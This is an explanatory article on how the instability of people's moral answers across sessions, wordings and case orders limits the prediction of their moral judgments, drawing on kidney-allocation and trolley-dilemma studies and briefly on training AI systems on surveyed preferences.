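# How far people's inconsistency limits the prediction of their moral judgments

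## What a predictor of moral judgments is scored against

People often answer the same moral question differently on different days, and this limits how well anyone can predict what they will say. Suppose two patients need a kidney transplant and only one kidney is available. Patient A would gain more years of life from it, but patient B has waited longer. A researcher gives a volunteer this same choice in ten sessions over two weeks, and the volunteer picks patient A eight times and patient B twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran experiments of this form in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, shuffling the layout between sessions so that people would be less likely to recognise a choice they had already made.

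Whether a prediction of this volunteer's judgment is correct depends on what it is scored against. Someone who always predicts "A" will be right in eight sessions and wrong in two. Someone who also foresaw the two B answers, perhaps from knowing how the volunteer had slept, would be right in all ten, but might still not know which patient the volunteer would favour after an afternoon of careful thought.

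A *predictor* is another person, a statistical model or an AI system used to predict what someone will answer about a case, or how they would judge it. The *target* is the answer, or set of answers, that a scorer checks the prediction against. The ten sessions provide more than one possible target, and a predictor can do well against one and badly against another.

### Measuring whether an answer repeats

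Boerstler and colleagues would score the volunteer as 80% stable. They divide the number of times a person chose their more frequent option by the number of times the choice came up, so with two options the score cannot fall below 50%. *Retest agreement*, the share of questions on which a person gives the same answer on two occasions, is lower for the same behaviour. Suppose the volunteer leans eight to two on every question in a long list, and that answers on different days are independent of each other. The two answers to a question match when both are the usual one (0.8 × 0.8, or 64% of the time) or both are the unusual one (0.2 × 0.2, or 4%), so retest agreement is 68%.

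Memory affects both figures, because a volunteer who recalls last week's answer may repeat it and so seem more consistent than they are. Experimenters therefore disguise repeated questions by swapping the patients' positions on the screen or changing the names of the characters in a story.

When people answer on a rating scale, researchers often measure reliability with a *retest correlation* instead, which is the correlation between people's ratings on two occasions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had people read about someone who could sacrifice one person to save five. They rated the act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), and rated it again about a week later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings shows how well people kept their positions relative to one another, but not whether they gave the same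 rating twice. Aldridge, Dovey and Wade (2017), in *Assessing test-retest reliability of psychological measures*, criticise psychologists for treating these two kinds of consistency as the same.

Ratings can correlate perfectly across two sessions even if nobody gives the same rating twice. In a made-up example, three people rate the sacrifice 2, 3 and 5 in the first week, and 4, 5 and 7 in the second. The correlation is 1, but the person who began at 2 is now at the midpoint, and the person who moved from 3 to 5 has gone from favouring the act to opposing it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong count crossings of the midpoint separately, as reversals, and these matter more than the correlation to anyone who wants to predict a verdict. The correlation also depends on who is in the sample. As Aldridge, Dovey and Wade explain, a more varied group produces a higher correlation even if each person's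 answers are just as inconsistent as before. Because the correlation describes a group, it is a poor guide to how far one can trust a single answer from one person.

### Noise, systematic shift and genuine change

A tally of eight to two leaves open why the volunteer wavered, and the reason affects what anyone should predict next.

Perhaps the B answers came in sessions three and seven, and nobody can find how those sessions differed from the rest. The volunteer may have been distracted or answered on a whim. This is *noise*, variation in a person's answers that follows no known factor. The best forecast for an eleventh session is A, with roughly a one in five chance of being wrong. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label of a piece of data. That definition works well enough where everyone accepts that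 a true label exists, but people dispute whether moral judgments have one, so it is better to leave true labels out of the definition. Whether a factor is known depends on the observer. A researcher who kept a sleep diary for the volunteer might find a pattern that another researcher would miss.

The B answers may instead have come in exactly the two sessions in which the volunteer had just read about another patient, who died on the waiting list. This would be a *systematic shift*, meaning variation that follows a known factor in a predictable direction. When that factor is which cases came before, psychologists call the result an *order effect*. A *framing effect* is a change in answer caused by describing the same facts in different words, as when one version of the form gives patient A's transplant a 90% chance of success and another gives it a 10% chance of failure. If the volunteer's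 answers follow the order of the cases without exception, a predictor who knows that order can be right every time, but the answers will look like noise to one who doesn't.

Researchers often look for framing effects by showing different wordings to different groups of people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such comparisons cannot, on their own, give an accurate estimate of the effects' size, and they tested the same people under different framings instead. Comparisons between groups can miss changes that matter for predicting individuals. If a wording pushes half the people towards A and the other half towards B, the group averages stay the same even though many individuals have changed their answer.

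The volunteer's two choices of B could also reflect *genuine change*, a lasting revision of the person's view. For example, after the eighth session the volunteer might talk to a friend who spent six years on dialysis, decide that waiting time should count for more, and pick B from session nine on. The right forecast for session eleven would then be B, even though the volunteer has picked A eight times and B only twice.

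Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reason that a change of mind based on reasons should generally last, so asking a third time is a useful check on whether a change was genuine. The check is not conclusive, because a bad habit can last as well. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, consider people who take fewer and fewer of the patients' features into account as the sessions go on. These people could be getting tired, or they could have learned through practice which features matter. Researchers cannot tell which from the choices alone, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

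### The next answer, the usual answer and the considered judgment

The claim that a predictor "knows" what the volunteer thinks about the kidney could mean that it can predict the volunteer's next answer, in session eleven, even if a slip or a mood affects that answer. This is the easiest claim to check, because one only has to wait for that session and ask.

A prediction could instead be about the volunteer's usual answer, or *modal answer*, the one given most often over repeated askings. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a similar scoring method for machine classifiers, which compares the classifier's output with each annotator's stable opinion rather than the label the annotator happened to give. The volunteer's modal answer is A, but ten answers are weak evidence of a preference. A person with no preference, who in effect flipped a coin each time, would produce a split of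 eight to two or more lopsided about 11% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues raise the case of indifference. Someone may steadily believe that either patient will do and still give a mixture of answers.

Or the claim could be about the volunteer's *considered judgment*, the judgment they would reach under good conditions for thinking, such as calm, full information and time. A tally of answers can't settle this claim, because the eight quick answers for A could all neglect something that would lead the volunteer to choose B on reflection.

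The best-known account of considered judgments comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) sets seven conditions. The person judging must have nothing to fear from the verdict and nothing to gain by it. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one. The judgment must follow a careful inquiry into the facts, with a fair hearing for everyone concerned, and the person must feel certain of it. It must also be stable, meaning that competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases at different times and places. If they decide "one way one day, and another the next", none of those verdicts qualifies. Finally, the judgment must not come from consciously applying an ethical principle, because Rawls wanted to use such judgments to test principles, and the test would otherwise be circular. The kidney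 choice fails the condition of an actual conflict because its patients are invented. If competent people in general waver over it as the volunteer does, it also fails the stability condition.

Twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described considered judgments more loosely, as those most likely to reflect our moral capacities without distortion. He excluded judgments people make hesitantly or with little confidence, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, an overview of the method Rawls built on these judgments, summarizes the requirements as the ability, opportunity and desire to decide rightly.

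Rawls sorted judgments that people actually make, keeping some and discarding others. A predictor may have a harder job, because a volunteer who has never thought about the two patients under good conditions has no judgment for Rawls to keep. The predictor then has to predict what the volunteer *would* conclude under them.

It also has to settle what good conditions are, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to the rule about confidence, which is that a hesitant judgment may well be dropped during reflection, but that is no reason to exclude it beforehand. For example, if someone with far-right commitments feels a faint, unconfident pull towards equality, excluding hesitant judgments removes the ones that might have corrected their views. Edward, in *Three assumptions of Rawlsian reflective equilibrium*, doubts that people would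 agree on which states of mind distort moral judgment. He adds that some moral information may turn up only in states that risk distorting it, such as the unease a person feels after hearing a clever argument for doing something. If the volunteer picked B on the two days when they were upset, Rawls's filter removes both answers and leaves A unopposed. If Edward is right, those two answers may have reflected something the volunteer noticed only because they were upset.

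The choice of target also determines the *ceiling*, which is the highest score that any predictor with given information could reach against that target. If the volunteer's answers vary at random, with a steady 80% chance of A, the ceiling for predicting the next answer is 80%. If the order of the cases fully determines the answers, that ceiling is still 80% for a predictor that isn't given the order, but 100% for one that is. The ceiling for predicting the usual answer is 100% in both situations, because the usual answer is always A. The ten answers alone are not enough to work out the ceiling for predicting the considered judgment.

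An estimate of the ceiling can be wrong if it misjudges why people's answers vary. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this problem in emotion labelling, where annotators disagree partly because the material is ambiguous and partly because they make mistakes. Treating all of the disagreement as ambiguity overestimates how ambiguous the material is. The volunteer's two B answers raise the same problem, since they might be accidental or might show that the choice was close.

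### Why the question arises for AI

Developers who want an AI system to respect people's moral views commonly survey those people once and train a model on the answers. Keswani and colleagues point out that this treats moral preferences as fixed. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who says one day that hospitals should share resources equally, and the next day that resources should go wherever they treat the most patients. A system trained on the first day's survey would carry out a policy that the doctor rejected a day later, and it is not obvious whether it should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some mixture or neither. A more ambitious argument about advanced AI is that, although designers cannot foresee every case, a capable enough system would understand its designers or users so well that it could work out what they would want in a case none of them had considered.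 This similarly assumes that there is an answer to find. Such a system might predict every answer the kidney volunteer gives, including the lapses, and identify the usual one. But it could identify which patient the volunteer really favours only if some fact settles the matter. If no fact does, the volunteer's judgment is *indeterminate*, and greater intelligence would not help the system find an answer.

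## How often people change their answer to the same moral question

People depart from their own usual answer about one time in seven on hard moral choices and hardly ever on easy ones. The most detailed evidence comes from the kidney experiments, in which researchers gave the same people the same choices repeatedly over days or weeks. People reverse their answers at a similar rate in trolley-style dilemmas, where someone can sacrifice one person to save several. Scores that combine many answers make people look much more consistent, partly because changes in individual answers tend to cancel out.

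### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler and colleagues ran two versions of their experiment. In Study One, the imaginary patients differed in how many decades of life they stood to gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many serious crimes they had committed. Study Two kept the decades of life gained and replaced the other three features with elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weight, and the hours a week the patient could work after the transplant. Each session had 60 choices. Six of them appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three of the six and people to be divided on the other three.

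Each person had 600 choices to make, and many dropped out. The results cover the 19 of 30 recruits in Study One and the 52 of 82 in Study Two who gave at least half of the answers. The figures below are for the six repeated choices in Study Two.

| Repeated choice | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
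| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Hard 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Hard 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the second hard choice, one patient would gain 10 years of life, has waited five years, is underweight and has an elderly dependent. The other would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours afterwards, but is obese, has no dependents and has waited three years. The answers split almost evenly between the two patients, yet participants gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Most of the split therefore came from different people fairly consistently choosing different patients.

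People varied widely around these averages. On any one hard choice, 15 to 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four answered almost at random. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six repeated choices. Answers were steadier in Study One, but two of its three choices that were meant to be hard did not divide people much. On the one that did, stability was 89.7%.

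Retest agreement, which compares two answers with each other, is lower than these stability scores. If every participant had been exactly 86% stable, it would be about 76%. Allowing for the spread in stability that Boerstler and colleagues report, including the people who never changed their answer, raises the estimate for the hard choices to roughly 80%. About one answer in five should therefore change when questions like these are asked twice. Two different people would give the same answer to these choices only 50 to 60% of the time.

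Keswani and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, used a similar design with many more people. They recruited 1,410, removed those who failed attention checks and analysed the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions. Each patient now had eight features, and the split between features favouring one patient and those favouring the other ranged from seven to one in the easiest repeated choices to four each in the hardest. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and they were most consistent on the easiest choices.

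That range may be too low for the general public. Fewer than a third of the recruits were included in the analysis, and people who return for a third session of kidney choices are probably more conscientious than those who don't. Both teams also gave hypothetical cases to people with no stake in the outcome, and doctors or kidney patients might change their answers more or less often.

Sacrificial dilemmas provide a rough comparison. According to Boerstler and colleagues, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 8 to 20% of participants changed their answer about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. Participants in these dilemmas decide whether to act at all, whereas those in the kidney choices decide which of two patients to help, so the similar rates are somewhat reassuring.

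### Which answers change

Carelessness explains less of this inconsistency than one might expect. In Study Two, participants were asked to confirm each choice and could go back and change it. They went back on fewer than 2% of the repeated choices, so they rarely noticed a slip at the time. When Boerstler and colleagues left out every answer that took less than nine seconds, average stability only fell from 93.1% to 92.1%. On the hard choices, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the evenly split choice. Keswani and colleagues likewise found that slower responders were somewhat less stable. These timing results are the opposite of what we would expect if people were clicking through without reading.

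How close the call was for the person matters more. Both teams estimated this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices between pairs. It assumes that people attach a weight to each feature, add up a priority score for each patient and tend to pick the patient with the higher score:

log(odds of choosing A) = sum over all features of weight × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose someone gives 0.1 points for each year of life gained and 0.2 points for each year of waiting. Patient A would gain 20 years and has waited two, so A scores 2.4 points. Patient B would gain 10 years and has waited six, so B scores 2.2. With a gap of 0.2 points, this person would pick A about 55% of the time. If B would instead gain five years and had waited one, B would score 0.7, and the person would pick A about 85% of the time.

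Real participants behaved roughly this way. On the hard choices in Study Two, the correlation between the gap in a person's scores and the stability of their answers was 0.43, a clear relationship that accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in stability. Because the weights are estimated from the same person's choices, this result could be circular. Keswani and colleagues therefore estimated the weights only from choices that were not repeated, and still found that people were less stable on choices where the options had close scores under those weights.

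The number of differences between the patients seems to matter much less. In one of the easy choices, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the hard ones, but stability was 99%. People have little to weigh up when nearly everything they care about favours the same patient.

Boerstler and colleagues conclude that close calls reveal the most about how a person weighs competing moral considerations, but are also where a single answer is least reliable. Easier choices are less informative. If someone always favours a patient who gains 20 years of life over one who gains two, that says little about how they would trade years of life against time spent waiting.

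### Changed answers and changed priorities

People can change their answers in close cases without changing their priorities. To look for changes in priorities, both teams fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then checked how often a person's models from different sessions predicted the same choice of patient.

In a study by Boerstler and colleagues, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. The researchers call this small gap surprising because one would expect people to agree with themselves much more than with strangers.

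This is probably partly because a model fitted to about 60 answers is not very accurate. To allow for this, the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, and even their session models agreed only 88% of the time. Real people's models agreed about 80% of the time, which is eight percentage points below that benchmark rather than twenty below perfect agreement. The comparison with strangers is also uneven, because it used models fitted to all of a person's sessions, with up to ten times as much data. The repeated hard choices are a better measure of how far people agree with themselves, and there the gap between roughly 80% and 50 to 60% is large.

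Keswani and colleagues define *model stability* as the agreement between two session models beyond what chance would produce:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. The score fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. This suggests that some people's priorities changed, because pure noise should make two sessions differ as much after two days as after ten.

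The researchers then divided the participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated choices | Model from session to session | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and then on fewer |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then used fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
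| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with shifting weights |

The table splits participants at the median of each measure, so about half count as unstable on each one, however steady the whole group was. It still shows that the two kinds of instability usually go together, since only about a quarter of people were stable on one measure and unstable on the other. AI models trained on people's choices made the most errors on the group that was unstable on both.

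There is only weak evidence that the people in the last group were changing their minds. Keswani and colleagues measure the movement in a person's weights by adding up the squared changes from each session to the next, so the total rises even if the weights only fluctuate around a fixed point. The total rose most in this group, which shows that their weights moved a lot, but not that they moved in a consistent direction. These people also spent less time answering than the 55 who were unstable only in their answers, so some of them may have been rushing. Or, as the researchers suggest, they may have judged each pair of patients on its own terms without trying to be consistent across pairs.

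A participant who picks patient A in the first three sessions and patient B in the last two may seem to have changed their mind, but the pattern could also be chance. Three A answers and two B answers can come in ten different orders, and two of those have a single switch. If people's answers vary at random, one in five of those who split three to two will appear to have changed their minds once and stuck to it. With ten sessions and an even split, chance would produce a single switch less than 1% of the time, so longer studies can at least rule out this kind of coincidence.

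Asking the question twice within a session is another partial check on whether people have changed their minds. If someone gives two different answers within half an hour, a lasting change of view is unlikely to be the reason. If the answers match within each session but differ between sessions, something changed between them, though it could as easily be the person's mood as their moral view.

Even a clear and lasting switch doesn't show why someone changed. It is also unclear why some people kept using many features while others came to rely on fewer. Those who kept using many may not have formed a view yet if their answers stayed unstable, or they may have thought the stakes called for weighing everything each time. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to rank the features and describe their strategy, but they asked only once, at the end, so the responses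 could not show what a person's reasons had been at the start.

### Why pooled scores look steadier

Psychologists who study moral character usually care more about general tendencies than single verdicts. These tendencies, such as how willing someone is to sacrifice one person for the greater good, look fairly stable. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2016), Helzer and colleagues surveyed 122 adults twice and found that they were strongly consistent in how much they favoured the greater good. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 people, each participant made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to sway answers. Participants' ranking relative to one another stayed largely the same, and once the researchers added up enough decisions, consistency was nearly perfect.

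In the usual dilemma, a person who approves of the sacrifice may care a great deal about the five people it saves, or may just not mind much about killing the one. Gawronski, Ng and Dale, in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, describe a method that uses four versions of each dilemma to tell these motives apart. A moral norm forbids the action in two versions and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, the benefits of acting are greater than the costs in one version and smaller in the other. Someone who acts whenever the benefits are greater, regardless of the norm, is highly *sensitive to consequences*, while someone who follows the norm regardless of the benefits is highly *sensitive to norms*. The method also estimates a general preference for doing nothing.

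The distinction can overturn a finding. In studies using the four versions, people with more psychopathic traits are less sensitive than others to both consequences and norms. In the usual dilemmas, they look especially concerned with the greater good because they approve of the sacrifice more often.

Each sensitivity is estimated from a person's answers to many dilemmas, so it could stay stable from one month to the next even if their answers to particular dilemmas changed.

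To see how much the pooling matters, suppose someone faces 20 dilemmas and approves of each sacrifice with a steady probability of 70%. This person typically approves of about 14, give or take two. A month later the total will again be close to 14, still well above that of someone who usually approves of six. But the person's two answers to any particular dilemma match only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3). About eight of the 20 answers change, and most of the changes cancel out in the total.

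The same thing happens with ratings. Suppose that people's general leanings account for 40% of the variance in a single rating, and passing noise for the other 60%. The retest correlation for one rating is then 0.40. If a researcher averages ten such ratings and the noise in each is independent, the noise variance falls from 60 parts to 6. The leanings still contribute 40 parts, so the correlation rises to 40/46, or 0.87, although no individual answer has become more stable.

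A trait can therefore be highly stable even when a person often changes their answers to individual cases. A predictor who knew the imaginary person's 70% tendency exactly could forecast the total well but would still get three in ten individual answers wrong. The pooled figures are much more useful for predicting who leans towards sacrifice in general than for predicting what one person will decide about one case.

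### Over several years

Most repeat studies last days or weeks, and evidence over longer periods is scarcer and less direct. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) went back to people who had answered six hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier and gave 301 of them a version with real money. The trolley was heading for bags that held other participants' $1 bonuses, and pulling a lever would divert it to a side track, where it would destroy other bags instead. The number of bags on each track varied across 15 scenarios, and some of the choices affected the actual bonuses.

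Earlier answers predicted later ones to some extent. People who had once failed to pull the lever when that would have saved lives were more likely to let the trolley destroy the larger number of bonuses. People who had consistently kept deaths to a minimum were more likely to do the same with lost bonuses. The link was weaker on other measures, such as pulling the lever when this did no good or made things worse.

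This is some evidence that people carry moral tendencies across several years, but it is not a retest. The stakes changed from imaginary deaths to real dollars, so a person could answer differently without having changed their mind. People did seem to treat the two tasks differently, since those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were less likely to minimise harm consistently in the hypothetical version but more likely to do so with money. There was also little variation to predict, because more than four in five participants chose the smaller loss in every scenario that put unequal numbers of bags on both tracks. More generally, Gawronski and colleagues describe the evidence on whether hypothetical dilemmas predict real behaviour as mixed.

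*Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?* (Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman, 2018) reports no overall change when a panel judged several dilemmas again after eight years. This finding is about the group's average, which would also have stayed the same if as many people had moved towards sacrifice as away from it.

We also can't assume that people's views are stable just because they regard them as moral. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, note that such attitudes tend to survive a direct challenge. They could still change over months in which nobody raises the subject.

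If people steadily revise their views, their answers should correlate less after a long gap than after a short one. *Moralized Rationality* reports retest correlations for a questionnaire about how far people see relying on logic and evidence as a moral matter. The correlation was 0.75 for people who answered again after two months, and 0.79 for a separate group who answered again after four. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation therefore seems to come from noise at each sitting, not from change that built up over time.

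### Separating noise from change with three waves

If a researcher asks the same people only twice, a correlation of 0.70 between the two rounds, or waves, is ambiguous. Everyone's view may have stayed the same while noise affected both sets of ratings, or the ratings may have been exact while people's views changed. The American sociologist David Heise showed in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation* (1969) that, given certain assumptions, researchers can use a third wave to calculate how much noise and real change each contribute.

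The idea is that noise reduces every correlation by the same amount, however long the gap, while genuine change accumulates. *Reliability* here means the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between people's views at the time, with noise making up the rest. The *true correlation* is the one between people's underlying views on two occasions, with the noise stripped out. The correlations that a researcher observes between waves 1, 2 and 3 are then

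r12 = reliability × true correlation between waves 1 and 2

r23 = reliability × true correlation between waves 2 and 3

r13 = reliability × both of those true correlations

Multiplying the first two lines gives reliability twice, along with both true correlations. Dividing by the third line removes everything except one reliability:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

Suppose the observed correlations are 0.70 between neighbouring waves and 0.65 between the first and third. Reliability is 0.49 / 0.65, or about 0.75. Dividing the observed 0.65 by this reliability gives a true correlation between waves 1 and 3 of about 0.86. In this example, people's views changed a little, but noise lowered the correlations more than change did. Someone who had only the first and third waves might conclude from the 0.65 correlation that views had changed much more.

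The calculation depends on assumptions that can easily be false for moral questions. The first is that the noise is independent, meaning that a slip in one wave is unrelated to slips in other waves and to the person's actual view. This assumption fits ratings and pooled scores better than choices between two options, because someone who really favours A can slip only towards B.

Reliability must also stay constant across waves for the estimate of true change to be right. If participants grow more practised or more tired, as may have happened in the kidney studies, that estimate will be wrong, though the formula still gives the reliability of the second wave.

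The third assumption is that a person's earlier view affects the later one only through the view in between. A temporary shift in views violates this assumption. Someone who reads an upsetting news story just before the second wave might answer differently in that wave and return to their usual answer by the third. If enough people do this, the first and third waves can correlate more strongly than neighbouring waves. With correlations of 0.70 between neighbouring waves and 0.75 between the first and third, the formula produces a true correlation of 1.15, which is impossible.

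Memory is the hardest problem because it can distort the estimates without producing an impossible number. If nobody's view changes and reliability is 0.60, all three correlations should be 0.60. But some participants remember their previous answers and repeat them, including any mistakes. Suppose this adds 0.10 to the correlation between neighbouring waves, but only 0.05 to the correlation between the first and third, because the memory has faded. The researcher then observes 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65, the same figures as in the example above, and concludes that reliability is 0.75 and that people's views changed somewhat. Both conclusions are wrong, and the researcher could not tell this from the three correlations.

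If memory did not fade, all three correlations would be 0.70, and the researcher would overestimate reliability but correctly find no change. Waiting longer between waves weakens memory, but it also gives people more time to change their minds. Shuffling the layout is a good way to disguise repeated questions about kidney patients, who are easy to confuse after sixty pairs, but it would probably do less to disguise a dilemma about pushing a man off a footbridge.

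## How order, wording and mood shift moral answers

Changing the wording or order of moral dilemmas can shift a group's answers by 20 percentage points or more, and training in philosophy seems to do little to prevent this. Passing moods have a much smaller effect, if any. Researchers measure these systematic shifts by varying one apparently irrelevant thing, such as a verb or the preceding case, while keeping the facts of the dilemma the same.

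### Wording

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between programme A, which would save 200 people, and programme B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read about deaths instead, and chose between programme C, under which 400 people would die, and programme D, under which there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

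Options A and C have the same outcome, because saving 200 of the 600 people leaves 400 to die, and B and D are the same gamble. Yet 72% of people favoured A and only 22% favoured C, according to *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021). Most people avoided the gamble when they read about lives saved, but took it when they read about lives lost.

Wording also matters when there is no gamble. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half their participants dilemmas worded in terms of killing and the other half the same dilemmas worded in terms of saving. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a lever would divert it to a side track where it would hit one. People were more willing to pull the lever when the text described this as saving the five than when it described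 it as killing the one, although both groups knew that pulling it would do both, as Demaree-Cotton (2014) recounts in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*. *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma* also reports that positive, neutral and negative wordings produced different answers among 591 undergraduates, although the effect varied with the dilemma and the number of workers.

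McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described the same outcomes in either positive or negative terms. When different groups saw the two wordings, the average effect was d = 0.50, meaning that the groups' average answers differed by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average). When the same people saw both wordings, d was 0.67, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the second is the average change in people's answers divided by the standard deviation of those changes.

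Published studies probably exaggerate the effect. Small studies with weak effects were scarce, and many results fell close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance, as one would expect if weaker results tended to go unpublished. The researchers corrected for this by adding 93 hypothetical results to balance the sample, which reduced d to 0.22. The correction is partly a guess, since small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons, but it suggests that the true effect is above zero and well below 0.50.

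The 146 experiments also cover a narrow range of dilemmas. About 85% of the effects come from the disease problem or a close variant, such as one with a different catastrophe. The close variants produced about the same average effect as the original. Other kinds of dilemma probably produced smaller effects, since the reported averages imply a d of roughly 0.3 for them if every result is weighted equally, before any correction. McDonald and colleagues found no clear difference between students and other people, or between online and laboratory studies.

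### What an average effect means for individuals

One way to convert d into a change in yes-or-no answers is to assume that each person leans towards yes to some degree and says yes when that leaning passes a threshold. If the leanings follow a bell curve and 40% of people say yes under one wording, a shift of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5) raises that to about 60%. A shift of 0.22, the corrected figure, would raise the share saying yes from about 46% to 54%.

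Wording changes fewer answers on questions where nearly everyone agrees. Where only 5% of people say yes, for example, a shift of half a standard deviation raises the figure to about 13%. In the original disease problem, the gap between 72% and 22% corresponds to a d of about 1.3, more than twice the average in the studies that reused the problem.

A gap of 20 points between two wordings means that at least 20% of people would answer differently under the other wording, but the share could be much higher. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would choose the safe option under one wording and 40 would under the other. If all the changes go in the same direction, 20 people change their answer. But if the 60 who choose the safe option under the first wording all choose the gamble under the second, and the other 40 do the opposite, all 100 change their answer and the group percentages are the same as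 if only 20 had changed. By the same reasoning, the share of people who would change their answer in the original disease problem could be anywhere from 50% to 94%.

The same change of wording can push different groups of people in opposite directions. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) asked participants whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Some participants read that the person deciding was "you", and others that it was a man called Jim. According to Demaree-Cotton's figures, 19% of non-philosophers saw an obligation for "you" and 53% saw one for Jim, while among philosophers the figures were 36% and 9%. In a sample with equal numbers of each group, the averages would have been about 28% and 31%, and the wording would have seemed to make almost no difference. Demaree-Cotton doubts that the change of wording is morally irrelevant, because people know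 things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's.

These experiments also don't show who would change their answer, because each person sees only one version. Someone who chooses programme A when the text mentions lives saved may favour the safe option under any wording, or only under that one. McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether framing pushes everyone a little or a few susceptible people a lot. A predictor could use the average effect to forecast how a new group would respond to each wording, but would need other information to forecast which members would change their answers.

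### Order

The cases people have just judged can affect their next judgment as much as the wording does. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996), which Demaree-Cotton reviews, a man lies about a likely defect in his car to sell it to a woman. The two are strangers in some versions and acquaintances or friends in others. When people read about strangers first and friends last, 88% judged the lie between friends to be worse than the lie between strangers. When they read the versions in reverse order, only 66% did.

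Professional philosophers are a useful test of how far order effects go, because many have studied the standard dilemmas for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside academia. They used three kinds of cases. Some contrasted killing one person as a means of saving others with killing one as a side effect of saving them. Others contrasted harming with failing to help, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person versus not offering them one's own. The rest involved moral luck, as when two people drive drunk and only one kills somebody.

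All three groups showed order effects of similar size. According to figures Demaree-Cotton draws from this study, order changed by 13 to 16 points the share of people who gave killing as a means and killing as a side effect the same rating. For the moral luck cases, the change was only 4 to 8 points.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Almost all the philosophers had doctorates, and about a fifth were professors who specialised in ethics.

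Each participant judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was always Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"), with 4 as neutral.

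| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Order changed ratings of Switch the most. On average, people who saw it first rated it somewhat good, while those who had just judged Push or Drop rated it slightly bad. Ratings of Push changed much less. People who have just condemned pushing the hiker seem to rate the switch more harshly to match, but approving of the switch first doesn't lead them to approve of pushing.

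This asymmetry affects how often people rate two cases alike. Only 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Reversing the questions could therefore change whether a person appears to see a moral difference between pushing and switching.

Other experiments also suggest that order matters for some cases and not others. In a study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), which Demaree-Cotton reviews, 94% of participants found diverting the trolley acceptable when that case came first, and 78% did when it followed the case of pushing a man off a footbridge. Pushing the man was acceptable to 46% in one order and 48% in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Petrinovich and O'Neill found an order effect when all the dilemmas in a series were of a single kind,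 but no major effect in two series that used other dilemmas. Predicting an order effect therefore requires knowing which case is being judged and which case came before it.

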